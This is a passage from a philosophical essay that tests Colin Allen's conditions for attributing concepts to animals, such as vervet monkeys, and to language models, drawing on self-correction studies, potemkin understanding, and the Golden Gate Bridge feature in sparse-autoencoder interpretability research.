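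Most of this evidence doesn't bear on Allen's conditions, which are about an animal detecting its own errors. A monkey that tricks its rivals hasn't made an error, and a monkey that ignores an unreliable companion may have detected errors, but they are the companion's. Young monkeys do improve, but to meet the conditions they would have to improve *because* they noticed their mistakes. They might instead become more attentive as they grow up. Or perhaps adults join in when a young monkey's call is right and do nothing when it is wrong, in which case the adults' responses would train the young monkeys as food trained the pigeons.

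Parellada says that vervets correct their calls in response to earlier errors rather than new stimuli. The observations he describes are compatible with this but don't establish it. Allen said that researchers had not thoroughly investigated his second and third conditions. So the vervets clearly meet the first condition and may meet the other two.

Experimenters have come closer to testing the second condition by letting animals decline a question. In a 1997 experiment by Smith and colleagues, rhesus monkeys had to classify boxes of pixels on a screen as dense or sparse, and they opted out of the boxes that were hardest for them. The monkeys may have been able to tell that they were unsure. But the boxes were still on the screen when they chose, so they might have learned to avoid boxes of middling density because answering about them often went badly, without monitoring anything in themselves.

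If half of all monkeys without the relevant concept could pass a test in this way, *P*(*E*|not *C*) in the invented example would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and the probability that a monkey that passed had the concept would fall from about 94 per cent to about 62. Learning of such a shortcut is therefore a defeater. According to *Animal Metacognition*, associations of this kind could mimic uncertainty in some experiments but are a poor explanation of some of the field's important results. Even the better experiments support Allen's second condition only indirectly, because doubting an answer beforehand is different from discovering afterwards that it was wrong.

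### A dead infant's call

In 1991, Allen and Hauser described how one might look for good grounds in a single case. Vervet mothers recognise the distress calls of their own infants, and when an infant calls, other females look towards its mother. Allen and Hauser imagine an experimenter who records these calls and, if an infant later dies, plays its call to the mother from a hidden loudspeaker.

If she looks towards the loudspeaker as she always did, they say, the result isn't evidence that she has a concept of death or that she lacks one. If she becomes agitated, she may be surprised to hear a dead infant, or she may think that it is nearby. To tell these apart, they suggest comparing a mother who saw a leopard carry off her infant with a female who only knows that the infant is no longer around, since only the mother should be startled.

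Allen and Hauser think the most telling result would be no response from the mother at all. Young vervets are rarely away from the others for more than an hour or two, so a mother who thought hers was missing should start to search. If she stopped responding within days, the habit would not have had time to fade gradually. But a mother might also fail to respond because she hadn't heard the call or was too busy eating to notice it. The obvious control would be to take living infants away and play their calls, but Allen and Hauser rule this out mainly on ethical grounds.

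Each of these comparisons is meant to lower *P*(*E*|not *C*) by finding something that a mother without the concept would be unlikely to do, but none makes it zero. The exact content of *C* also matters. A mother who ignored the call might have a concept of being gone for good, which would also cover a male who had left to join another group. Allen and Hauser accept that behaviour may not settle which of two concepts an animal has, but they think it can still give grounds for attributing some concept to it.

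Seyfarth and Cheney also looked for signs that vervets keep track of what other monkeys know, and found none. A mother called in the same way whether or not she had watched her offspring see the predator. Parellada suggests extending Allen's conditions to thoughts about other minds, and concludes that vervets seem to have no beliefs about what others believe. But Allen's conditions imply nothing about an animal that fails them. To reach Parellada's conclusion, we also have to assume that a vervet that understood what others knew would usually change its calls to match. That is plausible, though such a vervet might have other reasons to keep calling, such as letting a leopard know that the monkeys have seen it.

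### Are they sufficient conditions in disguise?

Parellada argues that Allen misdescribes his own proposal, because the three conditions are really sufficient conditions and the proposal is conceptual, although Allen calls it empirical.

His best evidence for the charge about sufficiency is Allen's claim that error detection "can only be explained" by something like a concept. Taken literally, this means that *P*(*E*|not *C*), the probability of error detection without a concept, is zero. The comparison with the socks is then wrong, because there are innocent ways to get blood on one's socks. Allen can keep the comparison only if he claims something weaker, for example that a concept is usually the best explanation of error detection.

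Parellada also says that Allen's proposal offers sufficient conditions and not necessary ones because it leaves room for other approaches to animal cognition. But this shows only that the conditions aren't necessary, not that they're sufficient, since good grounds also leave room for other approaches.

Allen could reply that his conditions are sufficient for *reasonably attributing* a concept to an animal, but not for the animal's *possessing* it. The word "whenever" does introduce a sufficient condition, but only for the attribution being reasonable, and a reasonable attribution can be wrong. This answers Parellada's charge as it stands. But Allen's claim is still too strong, because an animal could meet the conditions when we knew something that made the attribution unreasonable. Similarly, if we know that the socks belong to the paramedic, the blood on them is no reason to suspect her.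 Allen needs to add that we know of nothing that explains the evidence away.

A hypothetical sorting machine carries apples and pears on a conveyor belt past a cheap camera, and uses the camera's pictures to send each fruit left or right. A slower instrument then measures the fruit's shape with a laser and compares it with a stored profile of an apple. If the two results disagree, the machine sends the fruit back and adjusts how it reads the pictures. The machine discriminates apples from pears, detects some of its own errors, and learns from them without being given the right answer. It also has an internal standard that stays the same when the belt is empty. Yet few people would say that it has the concept of an apple, and anyone who had seen its plans could explain its behavior without assuming that it has one.

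If Allen's conditions are sufficient for having a concept, this machine refutes them, unless we are willing to say that it has the concept. But if we said that, we would learn only that the machine checks its own sorting, which is the kind of result Bennett warned about. The machine does not refute the conditions if they are only good grounds for attributing concepts to animals. Parellada's reading therefore makes Allen's proposal easier to refute, which is a reason to prefer Allen's own description of it.

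The machine also shows that we can't assume that the same evidence has the same weight for animals and machines. An animal that notices its own mistakes probably has many related abilities, because it has to find food, avoid predators and live with others using the same brain. An engineer can build an error checker and nothing else. *P*(*E*|not *C*) may therefore be low for monkeys and high for machines, even on exactly the same test. (Allen wrote his conditions for organisms.)

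### Conceptual or empirical?

Parellada's other charge is harder to answer. We can find out by observation whether a monkey tells leopards from other animals, detects its errors and learns from them. But he points out that we can't establish by observation that an animal that does all this may reasonably be credited with a concept. That is a proposal about how to understand animal concepts. He thinks the comparison with the socks hides this, because we already understand what murder is without reference to socks. We have no such prior understanding of what it would be for an animal to have a concept, and in his view Allen's conditions are meant to supply one.

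This also makes the figures in the invented example hard to estimate. Detectives know that blood on socks is evidence of murder because they have solved other murders by other means, such as confessions. But no independent method has established which monkeys have the concept of a leopard, so we can't find out by counting that 80 per cent of monkeys with the concept would pass and 5 per cent of those without it. We could test people instead, such as mechanics and novices on distributors, and assume that monkeys are similar. Or we could estimate the figures from a theory of how animals detect their errors. Either way, the reliability of the figures would depend on the assumption or the theory.

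Parellada is right about part of Allen's argument. Allen infers an internal standard from error detection, and then a concept from the internal standard. The first inference is largely empirical, because researchers can look for other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour and run experiments to exclude them, as they have with monkeys that opt out of hard questions. The second depends on what we are willing to call a concept, which experiments on monkeys can't settle. The fruit sorter has an internal standard, so anyone who denies that it has the concept of an apple rejects the second inference.

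Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, recommends that cognitive scientists treat philosophical theories as starting points for empirical investigation, so that they can sidestep disputes about whether it is appropriate to attribute mental states to animals, computers or even people. He would probably also prefer to spend less time defining "concept", since he has published papers called *On (not) defining play* and *On (Not) Defining 'Cognition'*. His recommendation is a sensible way to plan research, but a scientist who follows it may learn exactly how an animal corrects its mistakes and still not know whether to call what it uses a concept.

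One of Parellada's remarks fits the good-grounds reading better than it fits his own reading. He says that scientists might discover a physiological limit on which animals can have any psychology beyond perception, and that Allen's conditions would then be open to correction. In that case, an animal might meet all three conditions and we might still decide, because of its physiology, that it had no concepts. If meeting the conditions guaranteed that an animal had a concept, we would have to conclude instead that the supposed limit was wrong.

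### Criteria and symptoms

Long before Allen, Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished two ways of answering the question "How do you know?" His example in the *Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who answers that she has found the bacillus is giving a *criterion*, because the bacillus is part of what "angina" means, but if she answers that the patient's throat is inflamed, she is giving a *symptom*, something that experience has shown to go with angina.

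In that example, the criterion settles the question by definition. Many of Wittgenstein's readers have found a weaker kind of criterion in his later remarks about the mind. Someone who groans and clutches his leg gives us reason to think that he is in pain, although he may be acting. On this view, anyone who understands the word "pain" already knows that such behaviour is a reason to apply it. We didn't learn this by comparing people's groans with their pains, because we can't observe other people's pains separately. A criterion of this kind supports an attribution because of what the word means, but further information can defeat that support.

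John McDowell objected that if a man can meet the criteria for being in pain and feel nothing, we can't know that he is in pain from the fact that he meets them. McDowell preferred to say that an actor faking pain only seems to meet the criteria. The objection matters for claims to *know* what someone feels, but it is less of a problem for Allen, who asks only when an attribution is reasonable.

Criteria and symptoms are both more likely to be present if a claim is true than if it is false, but we know this in different ways. We learn from experience that a symptom is evidence for the claim, and could find out that we were wrong, whereas we can't fully separate knowing that a criterion is evidence from understanding the word. A fact can also change from one to the other. For example, a missing pulse was a criterion of death until resuscitation became possible, and then became a symptom.

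The blood on the socks is plainly a symptom, because you can understand the word "murderer" without knowing anything about bloodstains. Allen presents his conditions as if they were the same kind of evidence, and his move from error detection to an internal standard does treat error detection as a symptom of the standard. But his move from the internal standard to a concept is much closer to citing a criterion, because he defends it by saying what sort of thing a concept is.

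Error detection may also be a criterion in its own right. A toddler who points at a horse and says "dog", looks again, and says "no, horse" gives us a reason to think that she knows what a dog is. We would accept this reason without any theory about what is in her head. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* uses similar criteria for understanding a language, including coping flexibly with unfamiliar tasks and learning to adapt to them without help, rather than repeating things learned by heart or relying on shallow shortcuts. Like Parellada, the paper separates the conceptual question of which criteria to apply from the empirical question of whether a given system meets them. It concludes that the language models of 2022, when it was written, were close to meeting these criteria but did not yet meet them.

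Allen can't rely on behaviour quite so directly, because he treats it as evidence of an internal representation. In a footnote to their joint paper, he and Hauser set aside Wittgensteinian worries about such representations and assume that representations guide behaviour. If neuroscientists found that a monkey corrected its own mistakes without any internal standard detached from perception, Allen would lose his reason for attributing a concept to it. Someone who treated self-correction as a criterion could reply that the monkey still had the concept, and that the neuroscientists had discovered how monkeys manage without such a standard. Norman Malcolm and Hilary Putnam had a similar disagreement about whether evidence from a sleeper's brain could overrule what he says about his dreams when he wakes.

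## What the behaviour of language models supports

Allen wrote his three conditions for organisms, but researchers can test language models on them too. Discrimination is the easiest to test. A researcher can show a model some poems and ask which are haikus, or describe some decisions and ask which show the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already paid for it. Allen asks only that a system tell *some* Xs from *some* non-Xs, so current chatbots will meet this condition for almost any concept people write about. A teacher can reasonably conclude that a student who gets a few such questions right has the concept, but it isn't obvious that we can conclude the same about a chatbot.

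### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept. They treat a concept as a set of rules that determines what counts as an instance of it. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, *f*₀, is correct, and understanding the concept means having that interpretation. Nobody can check a student's verdict on every possible text, so a teacher has to choose a few. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any person with a wrong interpretation would answer at least one incorrectly.

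Suppose people get haikus wrong in only three ways. They expect lines of five, eight and five syllables, or they accept any three-line poem, or they think a haiku has to rhyme. Two unrhymed poems then make a keystone, one with lines of five, seven and five syllables and one with lines of five, eight and five. Anyone who accepts the first and rejects the second has made none of the three mistakes.

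There are 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, to sort twenty poems into haikus and others. If a machine might have learned any of them, correct answers about two of the poems would still leave 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Two questions are enough to test people only because people misunderstand haikus in a few predictable ways. If models misunderstand haikus in other ways, a model can answer both questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were all façade. The abstract of the 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* similarly claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

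Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkin understanding in seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and took a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to write a new example that met given constraints, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

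The models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For classification the researchers give a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models got about 27.5 per cent of the examples wrong. The models varied a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the writing tasks, and Qwen2-VL failed 62 per cent. In one case GPT-4o clearly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

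*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks for comparison, which is a serious gap. The researchers print examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people fail. The post also objects to the doubled scale and halves all three rates, although the researchers say they doubled only the rate for classification. Some of the answers are debatable too. For psychological biases, the researchers hired behavioural scientists to label forty posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Two sensible people could disagree about whether such a post shows a particular bias.

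Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, but it does depend on the definition of understanding. That definition is too strict because a poet who misjudges one line in a thousand doesn't quite have *f*₀, unless we excuse her mistake as a slip. It is also too lax, because Block's imaginary machine, with its stored replies, could have *f*₀ perfectly.

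Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that their results invalidate existing exams as measures of understanding in models. That would follow if passing an exam had to guarantee understanding. But if passing only has to give good grounds for attributing understanding, an exam that some systems pass without understanding may still provide useful evidence.

### What a right answer is worth

Suppose that the subject of the invented leopard test is now a language model instead of a monkey. Models with the concept still pass 80 per cent of the time, but models without it pass 60 per cent of the time instead of 5, because their training text contains so many answers to similar questions. If *C* is the claim that the model has the concept, *E* is its passing, and the prior is again 0.5, then

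*P*(*C*|*E*) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

If 100 of 200 models have the concept, and 80 of them pass the test along with 60 of the others, then 80 of the 140 that pass have the concept, a probability of about 0.57. For the monkey, the same result raised the probability to about 0.94. Each pass multiplies the odds that a model has the concept by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so a model would have to pass ten independent tests to provide as much evidence as a monkey that passed one. Ten exam questions on the same topic are unlikely to be independent, since a model that can answer one from its training text can probably answer the others in the same way.

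We can't determine from the Potemkin study how often models without a concept define it correctly. If the models that misapplied the concepts lacked them, then models can define a concept correctly nearly every time without having it, and a correct definition is almost no evidence that a model has the concept. If those models had the concepts but applied them badly, the study provides no evidence about how often models without the concepts would define them correctly. To choose between these interpretations, we would already have to know which models had the concepts.

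An obvious improvement is to require a model to apply the concept several times as well as define it. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this and found that models which passed the longer test were only modestly more likely to understand the concept. But they counted a model as understanding it only if it then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 72.5 per cent of the time, the average here, would get all ten right about 4 per cent of the time, and even one that is right 95 per cent of the time would do so only about 60 per cent of the time. So the models that passed the longer test may have been better than this measure suggests.

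Models can also apply a rule that they can't state. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four older models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B) 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial concept. One such concept might be that a field is good if at least two of three things are true: it gets a lot of light, its moisture is medium or high, and its salt is low. The examples also listed irrelevant attributes. The researchers checked that the examples were enough to identify the rule. The models often classified new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels of a relevant one.

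Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a stated rule counted as correct only if it agreed with the right one in every case checked, often thousands of them, while the researchers measured accuracy on 32 new cases at a time. People also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, so the gap is weak evidence that the models lacked the concepts. A model that can define a concept but not apply it is more worrying, because people who can define something can usually recognise it. Together, the two studies suggest that the ability to define a concept and the ability to apply it are weaker evidence of each other in models than in people.

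### Noticing mistakes

Under Allen's condition on error detection, a model may reread its answer, but nobody may tell it that the answer was wrong. Researchers call improvement under these conditions *intrinsic self-correction*. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results as mixed. In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and that some of the successes others had reported depended on feedback from someone who knew the right answer.

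A language model may correct a mistake without noticing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models, including a version of Claude that detected only 10.1 per cent of its errors but corrected 29.1 per cent. It must have corrected most of these without detecting them, presumably by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. When it was given its own judgement of where the error was, it corrected only 12.8 per cent. DeepSeek, the most accurate model at 94 per cent, corrected the smallest share of its errors (16.7 per cent), perhaps because it made mistakes only on the hardest problems.

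A model that can detect its errors should change its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. Stav and colleagues report enough to check this for five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The clearest results are for satisfiability problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each of several letters so that every statement in a list, such as "*p* or not *q*", is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the researchers asked Haiku to reconsider its answers, its accuracy rose from about 76 to 94 per cent. It corrected about 74 per cent of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected 68 per cent of its wrong answers and changed about 0.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini's accuracy rose from 97 to 100 per cent.

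Haiku did much worse on multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning problems. It corrected about 20 per cent of its wrong answers there but changed about 38 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, which left it slightly less accurate than before. It may have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones, so we can't be sure that it was more likely to change right answers than wrong ones, but nothing suggests that it could distinguish between them. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored worse.

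These results are good evidence that the models could detect errors in satisfiability problems, and much weaker evidence that they could elsewhere. Reconsidering helped most on the kinds of reasoning problem that other models had rated as easiest to check. This fits Allen's idea that detecting an error requires a standard separate from the response. A model that can both propose a solution and check it applies the same concept in two ways, and can use one to correct the other. But the imaginary fruit sorter also does this with its camera and laser.

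Developers can also train a model to correct itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several such methods, including SCoRe, which rewards a model for successful corrections. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate steps, and then improve overall without an outside checker. A trained ability can still be genuine, since schools also teach children to check their sums. But the training may be a defeater, because developers can train a model for this one task without giving it the related abilities we would expect in a monkey.

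### Agreeing with oneself

Researchers can also look for error detection by comparing what a model generates with how it later classifies that text. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or for a non-example. In a separate request, they asked the same model whether its text was an example, and they took disagreement between the two responses as a sign of incoherence. The responses disagreed about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, but only about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering.

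But a model's disagreement with itself can be a good sign. When GPT-4o completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and then said that it didn't rhyme, its second judgement was correct. An incoherence score would count this against the model, although Allen's condition requires this kind of error detection. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that never disagrees with itself may have made no mistakes or may have missed them all.

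Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the method to twelve kinds of test and 491 concepts. They tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. They scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete).

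Models' agreement with their own judgements averaged 0.89 when they had to write an example of a concept and then judge it, and 0.60 when they had to list several. On a yes-or-no question, 0.60 means agreeing 80 per cent of the time. When models had to support a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then assess that reasoning, agreement was no better than chance. Newer models weren't always more consistent. In a test that required a right answer for a wrong reason, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time, while GPT-5 did so about as often as expected by chance.

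Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a list that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for how much medicine each model knew. But the comparison included only ten models, and within a single model, greater consistency about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. The researchers acknowledge that some models may simply tend to say yes. Such a model would look very consistent because it would approve both its good answers and its bad ones.

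Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model detects its errors. To show that it does, we need to know that it mostly rejects wrong answers, and that requires an independent way to identify them. Stav and colleagues had one for the satisfiability problems.

Asking a model to explain its behaviour doesn't solve this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models, found that a model's explanation of its own error may not match how accurate or confident it is in other conversations. In December 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each. They chose the octopus in 37 of 40 conversations. When he asked for their *second*-favourite animal first, in new conversations, they usually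 said the octopus again, and then usually named a crow or raven as their favourite. He then asked whether they would have chosen the octopus if asked for their favourite first, and they all said no or probably not.

A system could catch its mistakes about haikus without being able to predict its own answers, so the models could fail Schwitzgebel's test and still meet Allen's condition. But Schwitzgebel's results are a good reason not to count a model's statement that it has noticed an error as evidence that it has noticed one.

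### What learns from the mistake

Allen's last condition is that a system learn to sort better *because* it can detect its errors. The experiments on self-correction don't test this, since they show only whether a model improves one answer, not whether it does better on later questions as a result. What counts as the learner is also less clear for a model than for a monkey. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish a trained system, such as one version of GPT-4 with its connection strengths fixed, from an embedded system, which also has access to resources such as the internet. In what they call a distributed system, an ability may belong only to the whole, such as a model together with the person prompting it.

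Suppose a chatbot accepts a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables as a haiku, then recounts the syllables and corrects itself. For the rest of the conversation, the mistake and the correction are part of the text the model processes, so they may help it judge the next poem. Its connection strengths stay the same, but Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that this doesn't rule out learning. She cites a 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues of networks that carried out something equivalent to a standard training procedure while processing examples, even though their connections were fixed. In this case the trained system does the learning, but what it has learned lasts only as long as the conversation, so it may well accept the same poem again in a new one.

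Retraining makes a lasting change to a model. Developers can collect the conversations in which it went wrong and adjust its connection strengths. If people found the errors, though, the model is in much the same position as the tree-sorting pigeons, which learned from an apparatus set up with the right answers. Liu and colleagues trained a model by giving it the correct rules for concepts of the "at least two of three" kind. It became much better at stating such rules, and also better with rules that used only "and" or "or", which it hadn't seen in that training. It clearly learned something general, but from answers the researchers supplied. Retraining would come closer to Allen's condition if the model's own judgements of its answers determined what it learned from. Even then, the learner would be the model together with the training program, because a model can't adjust its own connections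 without one.

A chatbot may also be able to save notes and read them in later conversations. If it wrote a reminder to count the middle line of a haiku twice, it might do better a month later, and would do worse again if somebody deleted the note. Wu warns against concluding from this drop that the learning happened in the notes. Stored material may be a finished answer supplied by someone else, or it may preserve something the model worked out, or the storage system may have done some of the processing. If the chatbot found its own mistake and wrote the note, then the model detected the error and the notes only preserved the lesson. The embedded system would meet Allen's condition. It seems fussy to object that the model alone wouldn't, since we don't deny that people learn from mistakes they have written down.

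None of these experiments shows a model discovering its own error and then sorting better afterwards. The evidence for models is therefore roughly the same as it was for the vervets. Models clearly discriminate and can detect some of their errors, but nobody has shown that they learn from detecting them.

### Using a map and making one

Wu's main argument is that applying a concept, however well, doesn't show an ability to acquire one. She imagines two programs that have the same map of six places, stored as a record of which pairs are connected. Both use the same method to find routes, and both correctly answer every possible question about the map, including new ones. They then receive reports of a different set of connections among the six places, covering all fifteen pairs. One program builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. No test on the old map could have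 revealed this difference, because both programs gave the same answers about it.

A program may sort devices perfectly by whether they have both a trigger and a charge, but this doesn't show that it could infer from labelled examples that a new category requires at least two of a trigger, a gate and a charge. It might adopt the new rule when somebody states it, yet be unable to infer it from examples. Wu therefore wants anyone who reports that a model "learned the concept" to say whether somebody supplied the rule or the model inferred it, and whether the model retained it.

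The Potemkin study tested concepts that were already in the models' training data, so even perfect scores would not have shown whether the models could acquire new ones. Testing that requires rules that the model hasn't seen. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 generated puzzles based on sixteen concepts, such as *inside and outside* and *order*. Each puzzle gives three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The model has to work out the change and apply it to ten new grids.

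The best of the eight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the new grids right, followed by Gemma 4 31B with 58 per cent. Qwen scored 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of something but only 33 per cent on counting. No model solved all ten grids in as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles. That is low, but Qwen would have solved all ten only about 1 per cent of the time if its chance of success had been 63.5 per cent on every grid independently. So the best models probably found the right rule for some puzzles, and for others found no rule or one that worked only on certain grids. The researchers chose to test only models that anyone can download, which excludes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

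These results are evidence that models can acquire some rules from examples within one conversation. Wu adds that a few such examples usually fit more than one rule. In some other attempts at such puzzles, a separate program checks the rules a model proposes, and Wu credits the combined system rather than the model alone.

A system that can't acquire new concepts may still have the ones it uses. The program that kept its old map still has that map, and Wu explicitly leaves open what it is to have a concept. Her argument therefore limits what we can conclude when a system fails to meet Allen's condition on learning. A model that forgets every conversation might never learn lasting lessons from its mistakes but could still have the concept of a haiku.

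### Having the concept and failing the test

A model that lacks the concept of a haiku will probably fail to write one, but a model that has the concept may fail too. Tests usually require something besides the ability they are meant to measure. Wu cites a 2026 paper in which Millière and Rathkopf call these extra requirements *auxiliary demands* and warn against treating failures caused by them as incapacity. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables, but a language model receives text as tokens, which often don't match syllables, so it might have the concept and still miscount. Similarly, many people who know what a Shakespearean sonnet is couldn't write one. In the grid puzzles, a single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong, so someone who had the right rule but copied carelessly would fail.

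This objection assumes that performance is only evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often leave unclear whether they treat performance as evidence of understanding or as understanding itself. To illustrate the difference, Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall. One looks the answer up in a table of observations and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other calculates it from a law of physics that ignores air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks that performance constitutes understanding will say that the first system understands falling better, and that a poor score cannot conceal competence. Someone who treats performance as evidence can say that the second system understands falling better despite its lower score.

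The objection can also excuse any failure unless someone tests it. If syllables are the problem, a model should do much better once the researcher prints the syllable count beside each line. Liu and colleagues ran a roughly similar test by telling models which attributes mattered and at which levels. The models then stated the whole rule much more often, but the hint gave away most of the answer. When the researchers added one incorrect level for each relevant attribute, much of the improvement disappeared. A model that had worked out the rule but had trouble stating it should have been able to reject the incorrect levels, because the examples contradicted them. Trouble with wording therefore does not fully explain at least some of these failures.

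The excuse is also weaker for some tasks than for others. Classifying an example usually demands less than writing one, so the 27.5 per cent of examples that models misclassified in the Potemkin study are harder to excuse than the 40 per cent of writing tasks that they failed. Even classification can involve extra demands, since recognising a slant rhyme depends on knowing how words sound. The format of the question matters too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that models seemed more competent when they chose between given answers than when they produced their own, even with identical material.

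Memorised answers raise *P*(*E*|not *C*), the probability that a model without the concept passes, while auxiliary demands lower *P*(*E*|*C*), the probability that a model with the concept passes. Suppose that counting syllables is so hard that only half the models with the concept of a haiku pass a writing test, along with 5 per cent of those without it. If the prior probability is 0.5, a model that fails still has about a 34 per cent chance of having the concept, twice as high as for a monkey that failed the original test. A model that passes has about a 91 per cent chance, almost as high as for a monkey that passed. Passing a test with heavy auxiliary demands can therefore still be good evidence of the concept, provided that the model couldn't have copied its haiku from the training text.

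## What evidence from inside a model supports

A model's correct answer to a question about haikus looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Researchers may be able to tell the difference by reading the model's internal activity. The best-known result of such research is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024.

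### Finding the bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from the hypothesis that a network represents each property as a direction in the space of its internal activity. On this view it fits in more properties than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Nobody could then find the bridge by looking at single units, because each unit helps to represent many things. To separate the directions, the researchers trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activity at Sonnet's middle layer. It approximates each vector *h* as a sum:

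*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is the direction of one feature, with length one. Each *f* is a number, never below zero, that gives how active the feature is, and *b* is the same for every input. If *ĥ* is the value of the sum, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part grows when *ĥ* is a poor copy of *h*. The second, weighted by λ, grows when many features are active at once. The autoencoder therefore does best by describing the activity with a few features from a very large stock. The largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on each token.

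The researchers labelled the autoencoder's features afterwards, by seeing which texts activated them most, and had not specified bridges as something for it to find. The inventory of features is incomplete, since about 65 per cent of those in the largest version never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and sums of features left up to 35 per cent of the variation in Sonnet's activity unexplained. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

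### Sensitivity, specificity and causal role

A feature is *sensitive* to the bridge if it responds whenever the bridge comes up, in any form. To check this, Templeton and colleagues used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in other languages, including Vietnamese, Russian and Korean, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature was more active on average than any other feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activity from text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that it responds to "the colored bridge in SF", which doesn't contain the name.

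These results show that the feature detects more than the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". They don't show that it is about that bridge in particular, because a feature for bridges, or for famous landmarks, would have responded to the same inputs. Templeton and colleagues also say that they had no rigorous way to measure how reliably the feature responds, since it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a given subject.

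*Specificity* is the reverse requirement, that the bridge is present in the input when the feature is active. The researchers had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the label fit the text in roughly a thousand cases where the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). They checked some of the scores by hand. The strongest responses were essentially all to the bridge, which makes it unlikely that the feature is for bridges or landmarks in general. Weaker responses included some to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

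The feature's weak responses are much more common than its strong ones. A LessWrong forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the feature usually has nothing to do with the bridge when it is active, so its name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest responses have the most effect on what the model does. That is a fair answer, but it means the feature is specific only above some level of activity, and how specific it looks depends partly on the level the researchers choose.

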